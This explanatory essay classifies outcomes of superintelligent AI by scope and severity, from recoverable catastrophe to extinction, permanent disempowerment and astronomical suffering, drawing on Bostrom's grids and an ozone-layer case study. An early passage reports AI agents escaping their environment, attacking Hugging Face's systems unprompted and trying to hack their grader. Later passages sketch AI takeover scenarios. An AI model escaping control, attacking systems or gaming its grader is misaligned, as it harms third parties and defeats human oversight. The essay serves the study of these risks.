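# Classifying the outcomes of superintelligent AI by scope and severity: extinction, value extinction and suffering risks

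## The outcomes in question and the focus on extinction

Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every domain that matters. Researchers have argued since at least 2002 about what could go wrong if someone builds one, and they have focused mostly on human extinction. But an AI could also cause a disaster from which people recover, take permanent control of civilisation while leaving people alive, or cause more suffering in the future than has ever occurred on Earth. These outcomes differ in scope (how many beings they affect) and severity (how badly they affect each one).

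### Basic terms

Most of the worry starts from misaligned goals, meaning that what an AI pursues in practice differs from what its makers wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives a simple example. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The designers have mistakenly made a subgoal the AI's top priority. More computing power helps with the problem, so the AI gathers computing power without limit. It kills people without hating them, because they are also made of matter and nothing in its goal exempts them.

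A far smaller case of misalignment occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears a swarm with the same goals and greater abilities.

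A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. Existential risk is a narrower term, which Bostrom defined in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under this definition, an existential catastrophe does not require extinction, because it also includes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses any chance of a worthwhile future.

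Different endings to Bostrom's calculator story can illustrate every outcome at issue. In the mildest, the AI seizes power grids and data centres to run its calculations, hospitals and supply chains fail, and millions die before engineers shut it down. The survivors rebuild, so this is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. In Bostrom's own ending, the AI turns the whole solar system into part of the machine, and humanity goes extinct. In a third ending, permanent disempowerment, the AI leaves people the Earth and enough to live on, but they never again have any real influence over the course of civilisation.

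*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines the last two outcomes. In a value extinction, some form of humanity may survive, but an AI runs the future by values that all present-day humans would consider worthless. For example, it might fill galaxies with calculators that compute digits nobody will ever want. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The AI in the calculator example would cause such suffering if it did its calculations by running immense numbers of conscious simulated minds that were in agony.

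### How extinction came to stand for the rest

Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "Badly programmed superintelligence" among the "bangs", his word for relatively sudden disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life dies out. He ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and put superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear holocaust, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. The paper also had three categories for existential disasters in which life of some kind continues. The concept of existential risk was therefore wider than extinction from the start, though people who adopted it tended to use it more narrowly.

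Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of research on AI alignment, wrote in 2008 about an AI that kills humans as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Bostrom remarked in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that most discussion of existential risk had dealt only with extinction. Sotala and Gloor similarly wrote in 2017 that earlier work had mostly taken the worst case to be extinction caused by an AI indifferent to humanity's survival and values, with value extinction as the main alternative. They considered Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) a partial exception, since it is mainly about extinction but includes some discussion of "mindcrime", the mistreatment of conscious minds that an AI simulates.

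The narrow usage reached the wider public on 30 May 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) referred to a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. The organisers therefore knew of other dangers from AI but chose to name extinction in the statement.

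Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Taken literally, the title describes an outcome in which no one survives, either to live well or to suffer. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) likewise covers only AI disasters in which everyone dies. It sorts them into five categories, according to whether the killing was intended and, if so, whether states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself intended it. Critch and Tsimerman say that they have left out other ethical problems with AI, and that the omission is no judgement on how much those problems matter.

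Classifying a scenario by its ending can hide much of what happens earlier, as the taxonomy's story of unintentional killing shows. Robots take over nearly all paid work and then political office, and humans become a small minority of consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than farming it, and most of the remaining people starve. For some years before the famine, humans are alive but powerless. If the machines had kept a few farms going, the story would have ended in permanent disempowerment and fallen outside the taxonomy.

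By the autumn of 2026, national broadcasters were putting the question in the same terms. Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) reported a belief within the industry that AI "could kill the entire human species", perhaps within the decade. CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026) opens with the old science-fiction plot of humans losing control to computers, which is a different outcome from the one in its headline. According to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said that the people building these systems believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. Tom's Hardware used that estimate in its headline, *More than 10% chance AI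 'could kill all humans'*. Trent thinks such talk is Anthropic's marketing, but he disputes the motive for talking about everyone dying and hardly discusses other outcomes.

Company leaders and staff used more guarded language when they wrote for governments. In September 2026 Amodei named as risks the loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He returned to misuse and loss of control in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he outlined possible legislation. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking for tools to slow development if necessary. The letter,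 which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in his blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, uses the phrase "emerging risks". Fortune (2026) called it "notably careful and slightly vague".

This wording is less narrow than the 2023 statement, but it names a cause rather than an outcome. Loss of control could lead to any of the five endings of the calculator story, including the one in which engineers regain control and people rebuild. The headlines mention only one outcome, and the policy documents leave readers to guess how far the harm would go.

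### Why extinction draws the attention

Extinction is easier to define than value extinction or permanent disempowerment, but its boundaries still have to be specified. Bostrom called bangs "the most obvious kind of existential risk" and "conceptually easy to understand", and the test for one is whether anybody is left. Recognising a value extinction requires knowing what all present-day humans would find worthless, and recognising permanent disempowerment requires deciding how much influence counts as real. Critch and Tsimerman's definition of extinction covers the killing of "all or almost all" humans, which includes cases where some people survive and humanity might recover. It excludes extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, partly because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent.

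The focus on extinction also requires little agreement about value. People who disagree about what makes a life good can still agree that everyone's death would be terrible. But they must assume, as Bostrom noted of his own definition of bangs, that being alive is not worse than not existing. If Schopenhauer was right that non-existence is better, humanity's voluntary end would not be a disaster. The assumption is so widely shared that a thousand people can sign a letter about extinction without discussing it.

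Fear also helps explain the focus on extinction. Almost everyone wants to live and wants their family to live, so work to prevent extinction appeals to both self-interest and altruism. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made this point in 2016 when they asked why astronomical suffering gets so little attention. They suggested that such suffering would probably lie in the distant future and affect small or strange minds for which people feel little empathy, and that thinking about it every day is depressing. They also pointed to optimism bias, the tendency to underrate bad prospects. That explanation is plausible, but the optimism bias research they cite concerns people's expectations in general and did not test how anyone thinks about superintelligence.

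Many researchers also think extinction is more likely than the worse outcomes, because an AI indifferent to people would have an obvious reason to take their land, energy and atoms but no equally obvious reason to make them suffer. Sotala and Gloor disagree and argue that s-risks are comparable in probability to extinction, since an AI might cause suffering as a by-product just as it might cause deaths.

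Careful people also had a more theoretical reason to see little harm in merging the categories. Sotala and Gloor observe that writers on superintelligence generally took both extinction and value extinction to leave a future with no value. If every failure is worth zero, only the distinction between success and failure matters, and there is little point in classifying the failures. This reasoning fails if some failures are worth less than zero, or if some futures under AI control would contain a fair part of what people care about.

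### What one word can hide

Althaus and Gloor objected to the term "existential risk". They wrote that Bostrom's definition lumps together events that lead to extinction and events that lead to vast amounts of suffering, although the second are worse according to many value systems. They also objected that people commonly used the term as a synonym for extinction. One of their examples was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which at the time described its subject as "human extinction-level risks". Both the broad definition and the narrower everyday usage made mass suffering easy to overlook.

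They added a case that the definition misses. In a future with 10^35 happy individuals, some event creates 10^25 unhappy ones. Because the happy outnumber the unhappy ten billion to one, the event barely reduces humanity's potential and isn't an existential catastrophe under the definition. Yet those 10^25 miserable lives would contain far more suffering than all of Earth's history.

The broad term "existential" is adequate as long as the same precautions work against all the outcomes it covers. Its defenders could argue that it was meant to pick out disasters that must not happen even once, and that the differences between them don't matter for this purpose. But Sotala and Gloor raise the case of a measure that makes extinction less likely and mass suffering more likely, or the reverse, and describing that choice requires separate terms for the two outcomes.

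John David Pressman, who writes about AI, makes a similar complaint about "p(doom)", the shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. In private he sometimes gave his own as 12 per cent, with the caveat that "doom" ran several ideas together. When he tried to separate them he arrived at seven layers:

1. Existential ennui. Machines do everything that people now do for one another, company included, and do it better.
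2. The loss of a hoped-for future in which technology defeats death.
3. Attrition. Autonomous weapons kill people faster than births replace them, and states that can rely on machine labour have no reason to reverse the decline.
4. Replacement by a successor species of AIs, which wipes humans out and goes on to settle the universe.
5. The "paperclipper", an AI that kills everyone and turns all matter into something meaningless.
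6. "Recipes for ruin", Michael Nielsen's phrase for inventions capable of destroying civilisation, which a burst of AI-driven research might uncover.
7. "Large-finite damnation", in which AI torments people instead of killing them.

Pressman notes that some of these are less bad than death and some are worse. He accuses people in the debate of sliding from one layer to another, so that they seem to agree more than they do. He thinks that using p(doom) as a political weapon spoils it as a quick test of whether someone takes the danger seriously at all, which is how he has heard it defended. As a comparison, he imagines a scientist in 1900 who gives a 20 per cent chance of "doom" from the greenhouse effect. That figure would not commit the scientist to banning industrial machinery, because it doesn't specify what the doom is or how it would happen.

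A thought experiment shows what is at stake for Pressman. The first of two buttons carries a 15 per cent chance of killing about 95 per cent of people and permanently ending industrial civilisation. The second carries a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, after which a sapient successor species spreads through the universe and makes a future 70 per cent as valuable as ours would have been. Pressman would press the second. If a paperclipper killed everyone instead, he would press the first. The second button carries the same risk to humans in both versions, so only what exists afterwards can explain his change of mind. Many people would reject his 70 per cent figure, and a reader who sees no worth in a universe without humans will choose the first button both times. But that reader and Pressman could report the same p(doom), which would not reveal that they disagree about value.

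Pressman's layers work better as a warning than as a classification because they mix different kinds of things. A recipe for ruin is a cause, and the ruin could be extinction or a collapse from which survivors recover. Ennui is a condition that people might live with for centuries. The successor species and the paperclipper both leave every human dead and differ only in what follows.

Classifying outcomes properly requires asking the same questions about each one, and Bostrom's 2002 paper provides them. He described the magnitude of a risk by its scope, its intensity (his term at the time for severity) and its probability. He plotted scope and intensity on a grid, with probability to be added afterwards. A forecast like Hubinger's estimates the probability that all humans die, but not the probability that people survive without power or in misery. Someone who starts from such forecasts will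 tend to leave outcomes without estimates off the grid. It is safer to settle whom an outcome would affect and how badly before asking how likely it is and how much effort its prevention deserves.

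## Drawing the grid of scope and severity

Placing an outcome on a grid of scope and severity takes five steps:

1. Name the outcome, including what happens to people and how it ends.
2. Count the beings it affects, and note separately how long it lasts.
3. Judge how badly it affects each of them.
4. Find the cell where that scope and that severity meet.
5. Estimate the probability, and keep it as a separate number.

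Most errors come from answering two of these questions at once, or from copying an outcome's position from one published grid into another where the same words have different meanings.

The grid classifies outcomes, and a single cause can lead to outcomes in different cells. Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, point out that an estimate of the probability of nuclear war doesn't distinguish a war that ends humanity from one that causes a global or regional catastrophe. "Loss of control over AI" is ambiguous in the same way. A description is specific enough to place on the grid when two readers would agree on who is alive at the end and in what condition.

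The calculator story's extinction ending passes that test. Everyone alive dies and no later generation is born, so the outcome has terminal severity and the widest human scope. The ending with simulated minds in agony shows why the second step counts beings and not just people. Bostrom's 2002 definition of scope mentions only people, so a count that followed it strictly would miss the simulated minds. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, widened the definition to include "other morally relevant beings".

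### Bostrom's six cells

The 2002 grid has three sizes of group and two degrees of harm.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Car is stolen | Death |

Bostrom describes the bottom right-hand example as a fatal car crash in the version on his website. An endurable harm may be very destructive, but people can recover from it or find ways to cope. A terminal harm either kills its victims or permanently cripples them so badly that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. For a single person, Bostrom counts permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal, so an outcome can belong in the right-hand column even if nobody dies.

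A fatal car crash and human extinction are both in that column. Each person who dies in the extinction loses what the crash victim loses, but the two outcomes differ in how many people die. A stolen car and a thinner ozone layer are both one column to the left. The theft harms one owner and the thinner ozone layer exposes everyone on Earth to harm, but people can live with either. Moving up a column changes only how many people are harmed, and moving along a row changes only how badly each of them is harmed.

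The comparison between the crash and extinction is exact only for people alive at the time. Extinction also prevents later generations from existing, and whether that harms anyone is a moral question. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom assumes that a life has the same value whether or not it has begun, so he can count the people who would have been born. Someone who rejects this assumption can still call extinction global and terminal, but has no obvious reason to give it a wider scope than the death of everyone now living.

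### Counting the same harm twice

Severity describes what happens to each individual, so it shouldn't rise when more people suffer the same thing. If each of *n* people suffers a harm of size *h*, the total harm is *n* × *h*. Someone who judges severity by that total and then multiplies by scope counts the number of people twice and gets *n*² × *h*. A hundred identical car thefts do a hundred times the harm of one, but this mistake makes them look ten thousand times as bad.

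The mistake is easy to miss because people placing outcomes on the grid rarely multiply explicitly. Someone might, for example, move damage to the ozone layer into the terminal column because billions of small harms add up to an enormous one. They may well do so, but the "global" rating already accounts for the number of people. To check for the error, one can hold each person's fate fixed and change only the size of the group. If the severity rating changes, it includes total harm.

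Outcomes that affect people unequally are harder to place, and Bostrom sometimes judges them by what happens to individuals and sometimes by what happens to humanity as a whole. He defines intensity as how badly a disaster would affect each individual in the group. Yet he classifies a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as a global endurable risk, because humanity could eventually recover. Many of its victims would not recover, and he adds that it could be a terminal risk of local scope for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups.

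The simplest remedy is to place one event in several cells. The Reich is terminal for the people it murders and endurable for most of the rest, so it belongs in both cells. A single averaged rating would understate the genocide and overstate the widespread hardship. People who agree on everything that happens in an event but disagree about its severity are probably thinking of different victims.

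### More rows and columns

In 2008, Bostrom and Cirkovic enlarged the grid with an "imperceptible" column for harms that people barely notice and a "trans-generational" row for outcomes that affect all generations that could come to exist. They also suggested adding "cosmic" scope at the top and "hellish" intensity on the right. In 2013, Bostrom kept these additions, split the generational row in two and changed some of the names.

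| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing | (Hellish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Cosmic) | | | | |
| Pan-generational | … | … | X (existential risk) | |
| Trans-generational | … | … | … | |
| Global | Global warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of ozone layer | Ephemeral global tyranny | |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide | |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Car is stolen | Fatal car crash | |

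The dots stand for five further examples that the comparisons here don't need: the loss of one beetle species, the destruction of an original Picasso, the destruction of cultural heritage, a global dark age and ageing. The blank cells are also blank in the original. Text copied from the figure's PDF loses its layout and puts "Global Dark Age" directly after "pan-generational", as if it were an example of that scope. This would contradict the definitions, because a dark age that ends cannot affect all future generations. The drawing is therefore a safer source for citing a particular cell than copied text or a search result.

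"Crushing" replaces "terminal", with nearly the same meaning: death, or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. "Severity" replaces "intensity". This can confuse readers, because in 2008 "severity" meant scope, intensity and probability taken together. In the 2008 book, "the most severe risks" may therefore refer partly to how likely the risks are. In 2013 Bostrom called the combination of all three "seriousness".

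The rows changed meaning too. In 2002 a global risk affected the whole of humankind "(and our successors)", so the top row included future people but they had no row of their own. From 2008 onwards a disaster could be global if it affected a large part of the population. The change to "trans-generational" is easier to miss. In 2008 it meant all generations that could come to exist, but in 2013 it means numerous generations, and the new term "pan-generational" covers all or almost all of them. A writer who takes the definition of existential risk from the 2008 book and the row labels from the 2013 paper will put existential risks one row too low. The mistake shows when a catastrophe is called "existential" even though it ends after a few centuries and leaves humanity's prospects intact.

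The grid ranks outcomes along each axis but doesn't show how far apart they are, and the gaps between its rows are very uneven. Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people throughout. If each person lives about a century, that makes 10^16 future lives, more than a million times the present population. The step from global to pan-generational scope is therefore far larger than the step from a recession in one country to a worldwide one, although the figure draws them the same size.

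The new rows also changed how Bostrom could judge severity. In 2002 he classed a ten-year tyranny as endurable because humanity would outlast it. In 2013 he placed an "ephemeral global tyranny" under crushing severity. These placements are consistent if the 2013 grid accounts for the tyranny's brevity by keeping it out of the generational rows, and uses severity only for what the tyranny does to the people living under it.

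Bostrom explains the bracketed labels in a note. An outcome of cosmic scope would destroy the potential of our part of the universe to produce any intelligent or self-aware beings, not just our own descendants. Hellish severity would cover states much worse than death, such as horrible incurable diseases. He says he will not explore these possibilities in the paper. But he marks existential risks as having *at least* crushing severity and *at least* pan-generational scope, so an endless hell would count as existential even though he gives no example of one. Sotala and Gloor therefore read too much into the absence of examples when they take it to imply that extinction is still the worst outcome.

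### The hellish column

In 2017 Sotala and Gloor removed most of the rows and put examples in the column that Bostrom had left empty.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinner ozone layer | Extinction risks | Global hellscape |
| Personal | Stolen car | Death | Long torture, then death |

They build the new column by analogy. Most people accept that a single person can suffer a fate worse than death, such as being tortured for a long time with no chance of rescue and then dying. If the grid has a cell for that fate, the cell above it should describe a civilisation whose members all live in such conditions. Whether such a civilisation could exist is a separate question from whether the grid should include it.

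Adding a column also changes what belongs in the column next to it. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists permanent enslavement as terminal. In 2008, with a "hellish" category available, he and Cirkovic gave permanent and extreme forms of slavery as an example of something worse than death. They may have meant a crueller kind of slavery, but both kinds would have gone in the terminal column in 2002, because it was the most severe one in the grid. An old "terminal" placement therefore doesn't show that its author thought the outcome no worse than death.

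The label in the global terminal cell has also narrowed. Bostrom's X covers every existential risk of that severity, including some in which humanity survives, but Sotala and Gloor write "Extinction risks" in the same place. That label leaves nowhere to put permanent disempowerment, though it might belong in the cell under the definition of terminal severity. The examples in a cell are only illustrations, so an outcome that resembles none of them has to be classified by the definitions of the row and column.

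### Numbers and duration

The scope axis is flawed in all three grids because it mixes how many people an outcome affects ("personal", "local" and "global") with how long it lasts ("trans-generational" and "pan-generational"). Torres (2015) made this objection to the 2008 version in *A New Typology of Risks*, using the example of a survivable germline mutation, a change in DNA that parents pass on to their children. The mutation may begin with one person and continue down the generations indefinitely, which makes it both personal and trans-generational, and the grid has no cell for that combination. The 2013 definition of "local" includes any distinct group, so one could perhaps put the family there, but that cell would not show how long the mutation lasts.

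Torres would replace the single scope axis with two. One records how many people an outcome affects in a given slice of time, and the other how many it affects over a longer stretch. Temporal scope is either "generational", meaning one or a few generations, or "trans-generational", meaning roughly permanent. For outcomes of global scope, this gives four combinations:

| Global outcomes | Endurable | Terminal |
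|---|---|---|
| Generational | Volcanic winter after the Toba eruption, lasting 6 to 10 years | Ageing |
| Trans-generational | Permanent worldwide totalitarian regime | All-out nuclear war |

The volcanic winter and the permanent regime both affect the whole world, but they are now in different cells because they differ in duration. This improves the grid and exposes a common error. If someone calls one outcome "bigger" than another but can't say whether it affects more people at once or the same number for longer, their estimate of scope has merged the number of people affected with the duration.

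Ageing is harder to place than the table suggests. It kills people in every generation, so its duration should make it trans-generational. Torres calls it generational because individual people die while the human lineage continues, but that distinction between individuals and the species has little to do with duration. The same ambiguity affected Bostrom's ten-year Reich, and adding a time axis doesn't resolve it. If severity is strictly per individual, ageing is terminal for everyone in every generation, yet it isn't an extinction. The placement makes sense only if a note specifies whose death it refers to.

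The mutation raises a smaller problem for Torres. If the carrier has many descendants, the number of people affected at a given time depends on the time chosen, and "personal" describes only the first generation. Describing the scope of an outcome that spreads requires both a starting number and a later one. The same would apply to an AI that first harms the people in one laboratory and then everyone else.

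Torres also proposes to restrict "terminal" to its dictionary sense of death and extinction. The argument is partly sound, because Bostrom and Cirkovic define an existential risk as both trans-generational and terminal, and their definition of "terminal" already includes the word "permanently", so they state the permanence twice. But under the narrower definition, a permanent global tyranny counts as "endurable" and falls in the same cell as much milder permanent harms. Torres still wants to count the worst tyrannies as existential risks, and so has to judge their severity separately. With Bostrom's broader "terminal" column, placing a tyranny in the grid already involves that judgement.

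Finally, Torres drops the imperceptible column, arguing that an imperceptible harm is just a very small endurable one. Torres writes that listing the two side by side is like calling a kitchen a "small house". This overlooks Bostrom's definition of endurable harm, which requires *significant* harm and so excludes the loss of one hair. The column isn't a logical mistake, though it is of little use for superintelligence, where nobody worries about imperceptible outcomes.

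Sotala and Gloor's grid has no row for duration, so a hellscape that lasts ten years and one that never ends fall into the same cell. Hardly anyone would regard them as equally bad, since only the first leaves open a recovery in which later generations live well. Leaving out duration also makes the columns harder to apply, because "endurable" and "terminal" depend partly on whether people recover, while "hellish" depends on how bad their condition is. Ten years of torture followed by rescue and recovery might be called hellish for what the victims went through or endurable for what came afterwards. One test is to imagine the condition ending after ten years. If that completely changes one's view of the outcome but not its cell, the duration needs to be stated alongside the placement.

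Sotala and Gloor deal with time elsewhere in the paper, in a list of three categories of suffering outcomes. Two describe the balance or amount of suffering "at some point in time", and the third is a total over all the lives that will ever exist. The list covers time, as Bostrom's generational rows do, so Sotala and Gloor had not overlooked the issue when they left it out of a figure meant to make a different point.

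The small grid makes that point better. All six of its cells are filled, and a reader can see at once that a global hellscape is to extinction as torture is to death. In the 2013 grid, the reader would have to find that relation among 24 cells, many of them empty or about beetles and paintings. The small grid is usually enough for outcomes of superintelligence if the duration is written beside the cell, as in "global, hellish, ten years" or "global, hellish, permanent". Classifying an outcome that affects one country or one group still requires the local row from the older grids.

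### Keeping probability separate

Bostrom treated probability as a third dimension in every version of the grid, and in 2008 and 2013 he suggested drawing it as an axis rising out of the page. An outcome's cell should not depend on how likely the outcome is. If new evidence halves the chance of extinction, extinction moves down the probability axis but stays in the same cell, because it is still terminal for everyone.

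Some current charts combine the dimensions. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* plots AI risks from a survey in which experts divided 100 per cent among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Its horizontal axis shows "expected severity", the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities. In the worked example on the page, a risk has a 20 per cent chance of negligible harm, 30 per cent minor, 30 per cent substantial, 15 per cent severe and 5 per cent catastrophic. Multiplying the number of each level by its probability and adding up the results gives:

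0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55

An imaginary risk with a 61.25 per cent chance of negligible harm and a 38.75 per cent chance of catastrophe would also have an expected severity of 2.55. The chart's vertical axis shows the probability of at least substantial harm, which is 50 per cent for the first risk and 38.75 per cent for the second. The second would therefore appear equally severe and less likely, although its chance of catastrophe is almost eight times as high. The average also treats a catastrophe as five times as bad as a negligible harm, which few people would accept if catastrophe included extinction. Such a chart may be a reasonable summary of a survey, but it is not a sound basis for placing a risk on a grid, where each level of harm would be a separate outcome with its own probability.

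Classifying an outcome by what it might lead to can also mix probability into the grid. Turchin and Denkenberger added civilisational collapse and s-risks to Bostrom's chart, then built a separate colour scale based mainly on the probability of human extinction over the next hundred years. Their rough estimate is that a collapse of civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. If the chance of a collapse is 5 per cent, it adds 0.5 percentage points to the probability of an existential catastrophe. The collapse itself stays in the cell that fits its own effects on people. Moving every collapse into the existential cell would add the full 5 percentage points there, ten times too much.

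## Placing catastrophes that humanity survives

The thinning of the ozone layer has been the standard example of a global, endurable harm since Bostrom's first grid. Unlike the AI disasters this field considers, it has happened, and scientists have measured it for nearly half a century. It therefore shows how much evidence is needed to place a harm on the grid, even in an easy case.

### What happened to the ozone layer

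A thin layer of ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs about 90 per cent of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In the twentieth century, manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals into refrigerators, spray cans and foams. According to NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, these gases drifted up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light broke them apart and freed chlorine and bromine. Over Antarctica, those atoms reacted on the surfaces of icy clouds and destroyed ozone, opening a "hole" every southern spring.

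More ultraviolet radiation causes more skin cancer and cataracts, and it damages crops. *The impact of climate change on skin cancer incidence* lists the thinly populated polar regions and mid-latitude countries as the worst affected, with Australia as the main example. Australia has the highest rate of skin cancer in the world, partly because of ozone loss and partly because its geography already exposes people to strong sun.

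Averaged over the whole planet, the ozone loss was small. *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* (2018) gives a level of 290 Dobson units before industrialisation and a recent level of 283, a fall of about 2.4 per cent. The proposed safe limit is a fall of 5 per cent. At ground-level pressure, 100 Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick.

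Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and every country has since ratified it. According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, the treaty has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The chemicals already in the air take decades to break down, so the ozone layer recovers slowly. Under current policies, the World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 everywhere else, according to its *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

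Those dates come from the 2022 assessment by WMO and the UN Environment Programme. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the executive summary of the next edition is available and the full report is due at the end of 2026, so anyone citing the dates should check them against the new edition.

These dates may also be too early. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of this material would leak and that its use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found otherwise. According to Down To Earth's report on the study, *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes. At current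 rates, this would delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, from 2066 to 2073. Even 2066 is far later than WMO's date of 2040 for the world outside the poles. The two sources evidently use different measures of recovery, so the seven-year delay shouldn't simply be added to WMO's date.

### Why the harm counts as global and endurable

Ozone loss is global in scope because it exposed people on every continent to some extra radiation, even though few of them live under the Antarctic hole. It is endurable in severity because most of those people noticed nothing or could protect themselves, and because the ozone layer is recovering. The harm was terminal for anyone who died of a skin cancer that the extra radiation caused. As with Bostrom's ten-year Reich, the outcome belongs in more than one cell, and "global, endurable" describes what happened to nearly everybody.

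A note beside the cell should give the duration. The 86 years from 1980 to 2066 are long enough to affect people born after the damage began, but far short of the "numerous generations" in Bostrom's trans-generational row. A full label would be "global, endurable, about a century".

The claim that people can recover from a harm also has to rest on a trend, because single years can mislead. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later, the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average extent of 9.6 million square miles. NOAA attributes the jump to weather, as an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica trapped cold air and gave the clouds that help destroy ozone more room to form. If ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak, the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger.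 Someone who looked only at the 2026 hole could have concluded that the recovery had failed.

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which nobody controlled ozone-depleting chemicals and production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. About two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065, and the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern summers well before then. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that the Montreal Protocol and its later amendments prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer, 2.3 million deaths from it and 63 million cases of cataract among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Only about one in 190 of those cancers would have been fatal, so even in this scenario most of the victims would have suffered an endurable harm.

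Uncontrolled ozone depletion would have stayed in the global row for a long time while more and more of its victims moved into the terminal column. Crop failures could have moved many more there through hunger. It seems less likely that the depletion would have reached the pan-generational row, because CFCs come from factories, and a civilisation too damaged to run factories would stop emitting them. The chlorine would then clear over many decades, and sunlight would make new ozone from ordinary oxygen. Classifying uncontrolled depletion as existential would require showing that people could not have survived until the ozone recovered, or that they could never have rebuilt afterwards.

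The harm from an AI disaster might continue even after human industry stopped, because a superintelligence that damaged the economy it depended on could repair the parts it needed.

### Where a global catastrophe begins

The terms "global" and "endurable" don't specify a minimum amount of harm. In 2008, Bostrom and Cirkovic suggested a rough threshold for a global catastrophe. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, is too small to count. One that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, such as an influenza pandemic, counts even if some region escapes. They left the definition vague for disasters in the thousandfold range between these figures.

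By that standard, the ozone thinning that actually occurred is hard to classify, because nobody has an exact count of the deaths it caused. Uncontrolled thinning would probably have qualified. If it had killed 2.3 million people in the United States alone, a world total above 10 million is plausible, though skin cancer rates differ too much between populations to simply scale the American figure up to the world's population.

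*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, defines a risk as catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, is geographically widespread and allows eventual recovery. A tenth of humanity is now more than 800 million people, about eighty times the upper death toll in the 2008 book.

Bostrom and Cirkovic counted deaths, however, while Grey and Segerie count people *affected*. The difference matters for their own examples. The 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, roughly 3 to 6 per cent of everyone then alive, so it reaches a tenth only if the count includes people who fell ill and survived. The Black Death killed a third of Europe and may have killed a tenth of the world's population.

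Some of Grey and Segerie's AI examples fit their threshold of a tenth of the world's population poorly. One is a cyberattack that cripples a single nation's financial systems. Only India and China have more than a tenth of the world's people, so an attack on any other country would fall short unless the damage spread abroad. Grey and Segerie also write that catastrophic risks affect "millions to billions of people", and a few million is well under 1 per cent of the population. The threshold is therefore best read as an order of magnitude.

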